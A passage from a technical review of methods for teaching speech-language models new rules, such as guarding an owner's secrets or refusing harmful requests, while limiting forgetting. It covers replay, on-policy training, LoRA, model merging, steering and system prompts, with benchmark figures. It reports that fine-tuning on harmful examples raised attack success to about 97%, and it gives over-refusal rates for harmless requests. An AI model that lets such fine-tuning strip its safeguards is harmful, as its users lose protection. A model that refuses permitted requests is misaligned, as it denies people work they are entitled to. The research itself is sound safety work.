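| The backbone, Llama 8B | Adaptor | 1.61 | 66.1 | 61.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama 70B | Adaptor | 2.20 | 69.4 | 67.4 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptor | 3.54 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Gemma 3 12B | Adaptor | 4.85 | 58.2 | 32.3 | −2.8 |
| The backbone, Llama 8B | Adaptor and LoRA | 1.61 | 66.5 | 64.9 | −2.5 |
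| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptor and LoRA | 3.54 | 69.4 | 52.9 | −10.1 |

The two LoRA rows are the most relevant to policy training, which usually changes the backbone too. With Qwen's answers, the model did slightly better on speech tasks but lost four times as much of its instruction-following, so a developer who tested only speech tasks would have chosen the version that forgot more.

Familiar answers aren't always better, however. Training on the larger Llama model's answers improved both speech tasks and reasoning, though it slightly weakened instruction-following. Perplexity doesn't reliably predict the damage either. Gemma's answers had higher perplexity than Qwen's, but only Qwen's made the model collapse into repetition and nonsense.

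When the new behaviour is a policy behaviour, the model's own answer may be what the developer wants to change. The developer then has to get acceptable answers from the model in another way, for example by sampling several and keeping the good ones.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

On-policy training uses answers that the model itself generates as it trains. Reinforcement learning usually works this way. A program or another model scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen text model that learned mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and on a robot-control model. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them substantially.

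The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58% in the image experiment. One of these measures weighted each change by its importance to the old task, much as the curvature formula does, so its weaker fit is another reason not to rely on that formula for large changes.

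The advantage seems to come from the model sampling its own answers. A very simple method, in which the model samples answers and trains only on the correct ones, caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. Another method, in which the model learned from wrong answers too, but got all its answers from outside, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

A small calculation shows why filtering keeps a model close to its starting point. If p(y) is the original probability of answer y, keeping only acceptable answers gives

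$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{P(\text{acceptable})}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = -\log P(\text{acceptable})$$

and no other set of probabilities that avoids unacceptable answers has a smaller divergence from p. Suppose a stranger asks about the owner's appointment and the original model reveals it 80% of the time. It says "I'd rather not say" 14% of the time, "Ask her yourself" 5%, and "I can't share that" 1%. Filtering leaves the last three at 70%, 25% and 5%, with a divergence of log 5, or 1.6. Supervised data that always uses "I can't share that" moves the model by log 100, or 4.6, to achieve the same secrecy. (This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the best predictor, but it explained 93% of the variation in the image experiment, almost as much.)

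For the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would change the model least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So a developer may not need reinforcement learning if the desired answers are close enough to what the model would already say.

Training on answers from the model's own family helps, but sampling them afresh during training may help more. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a text model learned programming from a copy of itself that also saw feedback on the model's attempts. The model forgot less when it trained on answers it generated during training than when it trained on a fixed set of the copy's answers.

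Filtering works only if the model sometimes gives an acceptable answer. It looks feasible for secrets, since the original Kimi-Audio withheld them from about 73% of both strangers and owners in English Tier 2, so some answers to each group were right. It would work badly for the child-safety behaviour in VoxSafeBench, where only 0.5% of Qwen3-Omni's answers took the child's age into account.

A model given an extra instruction can supply the missing answers itself. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes methods in which one model acts as both teacher and student, and only the teacher sees some extra information. *ParaBridge*, the study that made Qwen3-Omni more cautious around children, fits this description. Its extra information is an instruction to pay attention to the voice and background. The study therefore tests on-policy training on a policy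 behaviour in speech. The model's average over the six reported VoiceBench subsets fell by 1.7 points, but we can't tell from that figure whether supervised fine-tuning would have lowered it more.

Other work on audio models has different aims. *CORD* (2026) uses on-policy training to improve reasoning about audio, and *EchoDistill* (2026) uses a model's responses to noise-free audio to make it more robust to noise. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what a speech model forgets when it is taught the same policy by each route.

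### Costs, licences and conflicts with the new rule

The extra computing time depends mostly on how much old data the developer adds. Replay added 1.5% to the last training stage for Hsiao and colleagues and 10% for Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. In VoxPrivacy, it added 39% to the hours of audio. Replay can also save time. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that a low learning rate reduces forgetting but needs proportionally more steps, whereas replay allowed fast training at a high learning rate with little forgetting.

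Matching the original model's predictions takes more storage or computation than reusing answers. Storing a two-byte score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary takes 256 kilobytes per answer token. For 500 answers of 100 tokens, the total is 13 gigabytes, which is manageable. For the roughly 9 million words in VoxPrivacy's transcription data, it would be more than 2 terabytes, so a developer would probably run the original model alongside the new one instead of storing the scores. On-policy training requires generating and scoring new answers from the model throughout training.

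Some speech corpora are licensed only for research, so a company may be unable to copy a university's mixture. Recordings of real customers raise privacy problems, particularly for an assistant that is supposed to protect secrets. Self-generated answers don't solve either problem, because the developer still needs the right to use the recordings.

Replayed examples can also contradict the new rule. For example, an old dialogue in which the assistant tells anyone who asks about someone's medical appointment may still be a good example of conversation, but training the new model to match the original model's predictions on it would teach the new model to keep disclosing private information. Developers should therefore remove such dialogues or rewrite the assistant's answers before replaying them.

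Training on helpful answers may weaken a model's refusals, even when those answers break no rule. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of harmless requests in their 500 replayed examples from 30% to 50% for Mistral, in two task orders. In one order, over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, while attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8% (13 more harmful answers out of 240). In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, while attack success rose from 6.7% to 7.9% (3 more out of 240). The fall in over-refusal is convincing, but the rise in harmful answers could be chance. VoxPrivacy's results don't show whether its general data had a similar effect.

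## Can smaller weight changes, merging or steering prevent forgetting?

Several methods can reduce forgetting without replaying old data, but researchers have tested most of them on text models or speech recognisers, not on speech-language models learning a policy behaviour. In text models, a learning rate that adapts to the loss prevented nearly all forgetting, while filtering the weight changes after training reversed about four fifths of the forgetting. Steering and system prompts don't change the weights, so they can't cause lasting forgetting, but they can make a model refuse harmless requests.

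The table shows how close the tests of each method come to the case of interest.

| Method | Speech models | Policy behaviour | Voice-chat benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | Speech encoders only | No | No |
| Plain weight penalty | Yes | Refusals | AIR-Bench chat |
| LoRA | Yes | Yes | VoiceBench, without full fine-tuning for comparison |
| Loss-adaptive learning rate | No | No | No |
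| Adaptive regularisation | No | Keeping existing refusals | No |
| Interpolation and task vectors | Yes | No | Spoken questions only |
| Spectral repair | No | Refusals, as a side effect | No |
| Steering and system prompts | Yes | Refusals | AIR-Bench chat |

### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing the weights that matter most to the old tasks:

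$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here θ* stands for the old weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the old loss is to weight i. If every F_i is the same, the formula becomes the plain weight penalty that the Monash team used in its refusal training.

The penalty resembles the curvature formula but treats each weight separately. In the two-weight model of the appointment assistant, both weights have an F of 1. Training ends with w₁ at λ/(1 + λ) and w₂ still at zero, so the owner and the stranger get the same output, which is 0.5 when λ is 1. Training misses the solution that replay finds, (0, 1), because the penalty penalizes both weight changes even though they cancel out for the owner.

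*Less Forgetting for Better Generalization* (Zaiem, Parcollet and Essid, 2024) tested elastic weight consolidation, LoRA and replay on speech encoders fine-tuned for transcription. One encoder, XLSR-53, had learned from unlabelled speech in 53 languages. After ordinary fine-tuning on 50 hours of Danish, it got 10.99% of words wrong on recordings similar to the fine-tuning data and 30.41% on the more varied Common Voice recordings. Elastic weight consolidation lowered these rates to 10.35% and 24.44%, and LoRA to 10.37% and 24.70%. Replaying English speech with the encoder's original training task lowered them most, to 9.29% and 23.56%.

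So the penalty improved performance on the new task here. That may be because 50 hours is a small amount of data, and restricting the weights stops a model from fitting quirks in the data. The penalty might not help in the same way when the new task is to learn a rule about secrets.

Zaiem and colleagues also measured forgetting directly, by testing a smaller encoder on its original training task. Its loss was six to seven times lower with LoRA or elastic weight consolidation than with a baseline that froze the encoder for three passes through the data and then trained everything. LoRA beat ordinary fine-tuning at every rank they tried, but elastic weight consolidation needed a carefully chosen λ. Estimating F also requires some data similar to the original training data, which a developer working with another company's model may not have.

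### Does LoRA forget less?

LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, but the benefit varies a lot. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, compared LoRA with several other methods on two text models. They taught each model chemistry, facts about 200 invented authors, or how to follow instructions in Galician.

The table gives their results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. "New" is the score on the new task. For the first two tasks, this is the percentage of correct answers. For Galician, it is how often a judge preferred the trained model's language to the original's, counting a tie as half a win. "Old" is the average change in points on four general tests, including IFEval.

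| Training | Authors, new | Authors, old | Chemistry, new | Chemistry, old | Galician, new | Galician, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 0 | 29.2 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 62.5 | −10.9 | 89.0 | −14.3 |
| Plain weight penalty | 83.5 | −5.4 | 57.5 | −11.0 | 92.0 | −18.6 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 51.7 | −2.1 | 90.5 | −13.4 |
| Fixed low learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 56.7 | +0.6 | 77.5 | −0.7 |
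| Halfway interpolation | 82.5 | −15.7 | 56.7 | −11.0 | 85.5 | −15.1 |
| Loss-adaptive learning rate | 83.3 | +0.1 | 65.0 | −1.6 | 90.0 | −2.4 |

Across both models and all three tasks, LoRA reduced the average loss from 10.3 points to 6.1. It prevented most of the forgetting on chemistry, but the Qwen model also learned much less. It prevented almost none on Galician, where the model's IFEval score fell by 45.6 points, compared with 25.1 after full fine-tuning. The team tuned each method's learning rate separately for the best score on the new task, so these differences don't come from LoRA's low rank alone.

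The results on speech are just as mixed. In the LLaMA-Omni experiments, LoRA's advantage on typed questions disappeared at a higher rank. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (Gündüz, 2026) used LoRA of rank 32 to train a Whisper model on 997 hours of Turkish speech. The error rate fell by about 3 points, to 9.02%, on a public test of media recordings. But it rose from 10.92% to 13.49% on another team's set of 100 recordings of read sentences, prepared in 20 versions with varying noise and compression.

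LoRA is a sensible default, then, since it is cheap and often helps, but developers still need to test for forgetting.

### A learning rate that follows the loss

The best results in the table come from changing only the learning rate. Prashant and colleagues start from the observation that a batch with a high loss can produce a large gradient, and so a large and possibly damaging step. Under some smoothness assumptions, they prove that one step of plain gradient descent raises the old loss by at most

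$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term dominates when η is small. To keep it roughly constant, they set the learning rate at step i to

$$\eta_i = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L_i + \varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right)$$

where L̄ is a running average of recent losses and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An average loss of 4 halves the rate compared with a loss of 1, and a loss of 0.25 doubles it. Training therefore starts slowly and speeds up as the model learns, whereas the usual schedule reaches its highest rate early and then slows down.

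This reduced the total loss on the old tests by 93% across the six combinations of model and task, and the models performed about as well on the new tasks as with ordinary fine-tuning. A fixed low learning rate prevented nearly as much forgetting but usually left the models noticeably worse at the new task. Every run made at most five passes through the data, so longer training at the low rate might have closed some of that gap.

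The proof doesn't fully explain the result because the experiments used AdamW, a training method that rescales the gradient for each weight. The size of a step therefore depends much less on the gradient's size than the proof assumes.

The study also found that ordinary fine-tuning on the invented authors shortened the Qwen model's IFEval answers from an average of 1,721 characters to 572, a kind of damage that would matter for a voice assistant. IFEval often asks for a minimum length or a certain number of items, so short answers can fail even when the model still understands the instruction. The fine-tuning data presented facts about the invented authors as short questions and answers, much like policy data full of brief refusals.

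VoiceBench might only partly detect this. Its IFEval subset should detect it, but the judge on AlpacaEval and CommonEval scores concise answers higher, so those ratings could stay the same or rise. Comparing average answer length before and after training would be a useful extra check and takes almost no effort.

The schedule would be easy to use on a speech-language model, but it could work poorly on policy data. If hundreds of desired answers are nearly identical, the loss may soon fall close to zero, and the model would then train at the schedule's maximum rate on examples it has little left to learn from.

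### Tighter limits on risky examples

Adaptive regularisation changes how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour from one batch to the next. In Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, the loss at step t is

$$L_t = (1-\beta_t)\,L_{\text{new}} + \beta_t\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

L_KL is the KL divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's. The risk score s_t runs from 0 to 1 and comes from either a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations or an LLM judge. If β ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, a risk score of 0.75 gives β = 0.7, so L_KL gets 70% of the weight.

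The team trained five text models on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes. Ordinary fine-tuning raised their attack success rates from below 9% to about 97%. With adaptive regularisation, the rates ended between 1.7% and 9.1%, close to where they began.

These figures don't measure how much the method hinders learning a behaviour the developer wants, because the aim here was to keep the model from learning from the examples. The method would also work against a developer teaching new refusals. Harmful requests get the highest risk scores, so training would keep the model closest to its old answers on the requests where those answers need to change. For a policy behaviour, the limit should be weak on requests the rule covers and strong on everything else.

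### Mixing the old and new weights

A developer can also wait until training is finished and then blend the two models:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}}$$

If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.80, merging with α = 0.4 gives 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.62. Weakening a LoRA addition after training is the same operation, which Tang and colleagues applied to SALMONN.

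According to the curvature formula, stopping halfway between the old and new models does a quarter of the damage. In the two-weight model, it also achieves three quarters of the improvement in the new loss, but the owner and the stranger both get an output of 0.5. Interpolation can only reach points on the straight line between the old and new models, and the solution that distinguishes the two voices isn't on that line.

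Two text studies disagree about how well interpolation works. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two small models on seven tasks and found that interpolation reversed 76% of the damage to other abilities while keeping 97.5% of the score on the new task. In experiments by Prashant and colleagues, halfway interpolation did more damage than ordinary fine-tuning in five of six cases. Prashant and colleagues chose the settings that gave each method its best new-task score, so their interpolated models may have come from more aggressive training runs.

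Gündüz trained a larger Whisper model with LoRA on 875 hours of more varied Turkish speech, then tried interpolation. Training had raised the error rate on the full set of independent recordings only from 8.26% to 8.34%, so there was little damage to repair. Mixing in the original weights made the model worse on the main test used to choose between versions and hardly changed its result on the independent recordings.

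Averaging three checkpoints from the same training run worked better. It lowered the error rate on the main selection test from 20.28% to 17.01%, and the error rate on the independent recordings, 8.16%, was indistinguishable from the original model's. Averaging two of the earlier fine-tuned models didn't help. Like both of those models, the average was worse than the original on noisy and compressed speech.

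The choice of α depends on which test the developer uses. On 120 recordings from the same sources as the training data, one of Gündüz's fine-tuned models had an error rate of 7.52%, compared with 8.00% for the original model. On the other team's recordings, the fine-tuned model had a higher error rate than the original, 12.24% compared with 10.92%. A developer who relied on the first test would mix in too little of the original model. VoxPrivacy's transcription tests have a similar weakness.

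### Adding and trimming task vectors

A task vector is the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights, τ = θ_new − θ_old. Developers can scale several of these and add them to one original model:

$$\hat\theta = \theta_{\text{old}} + \sum_k \alpha_k \tau_k$$

With one vector, this is just interpolation. A developer could in principle use several vectors by training one copy of a model to keep secrets and another to be careful with children, then combining them.

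Jing, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector*, used this approach on a Whisper model that can transcribe Chinese and translate it into English. For each of ten names that the model got wrong, such as Goethe and the Berlin Wall, they fine-tuned a separate copy to translate synthetic sentences containing that name. Translation improved greatly, but Chinese transcription collapsed.

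They then combined each fine-tuned copy with the original in four ways: plain averaging, task arithmetic (the formula above), TIES and DARE. TIES keeps only the largest half of the changes, while DARE drops half at random and doubles the rest. (When there are several vectors, TIES also leaves out changes whose direction conflicts with the majority.) The table shows averages over the ten names. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.

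| Model | Translation, BLEU | Chinese characters wrong, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 67.9 | Collapsed, no figure given |
| Plain average | 67.0 | 18.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 67.0 | 13.8 |
| DARE | 66.9 | 13.2 |
| TIES | 65.5 | 9.7 |

TIES brought the average error rate back to its original level and kept 93% of the gain in translation. But results varied widely by topic, with the error rate falling from 10.0% to 5.9% on sentences about Neuschwanstein Castle and rising from 10.1% to 21.8% on those about the Berlin Wall. The transcription tests also used the same names and the same kind of synthetic speech as the training data, so they don't show whether the model recovered its ability to transcribe Chinese in general.

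Jing and colleagues also do not make clear how much of each task vector they kept. They say that the α values add up to 1, but a single vector would then have an α of 1, and plain task arithmetic would return the fine-tuned model unchanged. Translation got worse when they combined vectors for more names, so combining vectors for several policies may carry a similar risk.

Still, this is the clearest case in which merging reversed forgetting in a speech model. Hsiao and colleagues had little success with merging, but they tried only mild versions.

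### Filtering a weight change

Spectral repair is meant to separate the useful part of a weight change from the rest. Abro and Tahir argue that fine-tuning produces a few strong patterns that carry the new task, plus noise from training on small random batches. The noise can harm old tasks without helping the new one.

Their method takes the change to each weight matrix, Δ = W_new − W_old, and splits it into a sum of simple patterns using the singular value decomposition. It then keeps only the patterns above a threshold τ:

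$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{old}} + \sum_{i:\ s_i > \tau} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The singular value s_i is the strength of pattern i, and the vectors u_i and v_i define its shape. For a square matrix, the cut-off τ is about 2.86 times the median singular value, a rule from the statistical theory of noisy matrices. If the singular values were 10, 4, 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the median would be 1 and τ about 2.86, so the method would keep the first two patterns. The method needs both sets of weights but no data, and takes minutes on one graphics processor for models of this size.

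The repair was tested on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after full fine-tuning. In the worst case, medical training lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair recovered 88% of that loss, bringing accuracy back to about 82%. Most of the mathematical ability must therefore have survived in the fine-tuned weights or the original weights, even though the fine-tuned model could hardly use it.

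Overall, the repair reversed 81% of the damage and kept 97% of the score on the new tasks, almost the same as interpolation. Its main advantage was that it kept 73% of the accidental improvements on other tests, while interpolation kept 56%. Interpolation is simpler and might work about as well for a developer who mainly wants to keep a new rule and recover old abilities.

The repair also moved refusals back towards the original model. Training on factual questions raised the Qwen model's refusal rate for harmless requests from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the repair lowered it to 4.0%. But medical training raised its refusal rate for harmful requests from 95.0% to 99.5%, and the repair lowered it to 91.5%. None of these models was being fine-tuned to refuse, so it isn't known whether the repair would keep a refusal rule a developer had deliberately taught.

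This method is also a poor match for LoRA. A rank-32 change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has only 32 nonzero singular values, so the median is zero and the method would remove nothing except rounding errors. Abro and Tahir cite evidence that forgetting under LoRA comes from strong new patterns unlike those in the original weights, and the method would keep those new patterns. The fully trained encoder in VoxPrivacy would be a better test.

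### Steering a model towards refusal

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it generates an answer. Removing the vector restores the original model exactly, but steering may affect how the model handles other requests while the vector is in use.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, built such a vector for spoken requests. They ran 100 harmful spoken questions through a model with and without the added text "I cannot assist with that", and took the average difference in activations, v. To protect harmless requests, they found the ten directions in which activations vary most across harmless questions, and removed those directions from v:

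$$h' = h + \alpha\,(I - UU^\top)\,v$$

The columns of U are the ten directions, h is the original activation, and α is 0.1. For example, if v is (3, 4) and harmless questions vary only along the first axis, the method removes the 3 and adds (0, 0.4).

On Qwen2-Audio, steering lowered attack success from 51.6% to 10.8%. The model's AIR-Bench chat score, averaged over five runs, was 7.38 out of 10 both with and without steering. On Kimi-Audio, attack success fell from 15.6% to 10.0% and the chat score fell from 7.20 to 7.10. These are good results for conversation, but unlike VoiceBench, AIR-Bench doesn't test instructions about the form of an answer.

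The team also tested three newer models on 250 harmful questions and 250 harmless near-copies. The table compares steering with AdaShield, a written instruction to check the audio and reply "I am sorry" if it is harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, steering | Attack success, AdaShield | Harmless refused, original | Harmless refused, steering | Harmless refused, AdaShield |
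|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 31.2 | 25.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 55.2 |
| Voxtral Mini | 34.0 | 30.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 54.0 |

Steering caused almost no extra refusals of harmless questions, but it reduced harmful answers much less than it had on Qwen2-Audio. Only the drop in harmful answers for Qwen2.5-Omni is large enough to be convincing when the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples.

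For the other two models, it isn't even clear that steering made them refuse more. The study reports a balanced refusal rate,

$$B = \frac{1 + R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{harmless}}}{2}$$

where each R is a share of questions refused. For Voxtral Mini, B fell from 71.4% to 69.2%. Together with the refusals of harmless questions, this implies that open refusals of harmful ones fell from about 43% to 39%.

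Lin and colleagues also compared steering with the Monash team's representation method, which changes the weights. After Qwen2-Audio was trained with that method on the same 100 pairs of questions, 52.4% of attacks still succeeded. But the Monash team had used many more examples, so the comparison mainly shows that steering needs less data.

Steering in this form can't teach an assistant to keep its owner's secrets from strangers, because it adds the same vector whoever is speaking. In the two-weight model, this is equivalent to subtracting a constant from the output, so the assistant refuses the owner as well as the stranger. A separate voice-recognition system could switch the vector on for strangers, but the assistant's privacy would then depend on that system. Getting a useful vector from the sound itself is also difficult. When the team computed one from the difference between harmful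 and harmless speech, the attack success rate on Qwen2-Audio rose to 84.0%.

### System prompts

A system prompt is the simplest way to add a rule, and it also leaves the weights unchanged. However, with the AdaShield prompt, all three newer models refused more than half of the harmless near-copies, and Kimi-Audio's chat score fell from 7.20 to 6.72, a larger drop than steering caused.

The effect depends heavily on the prompt's wording. With a different safety prompt in the same study, the three models refused only 11% to 12% of harmless questions, but attack success barely fell on two of them. A short instruction restored refusals in Roh and colleagues' fine-tuned speech models, but those models had already learned to refuse.

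Prompts work less well when the rule depends on telling voices apart. Zhan and colleagues' two models protected the bystander less than half the time when given only a written instruction.
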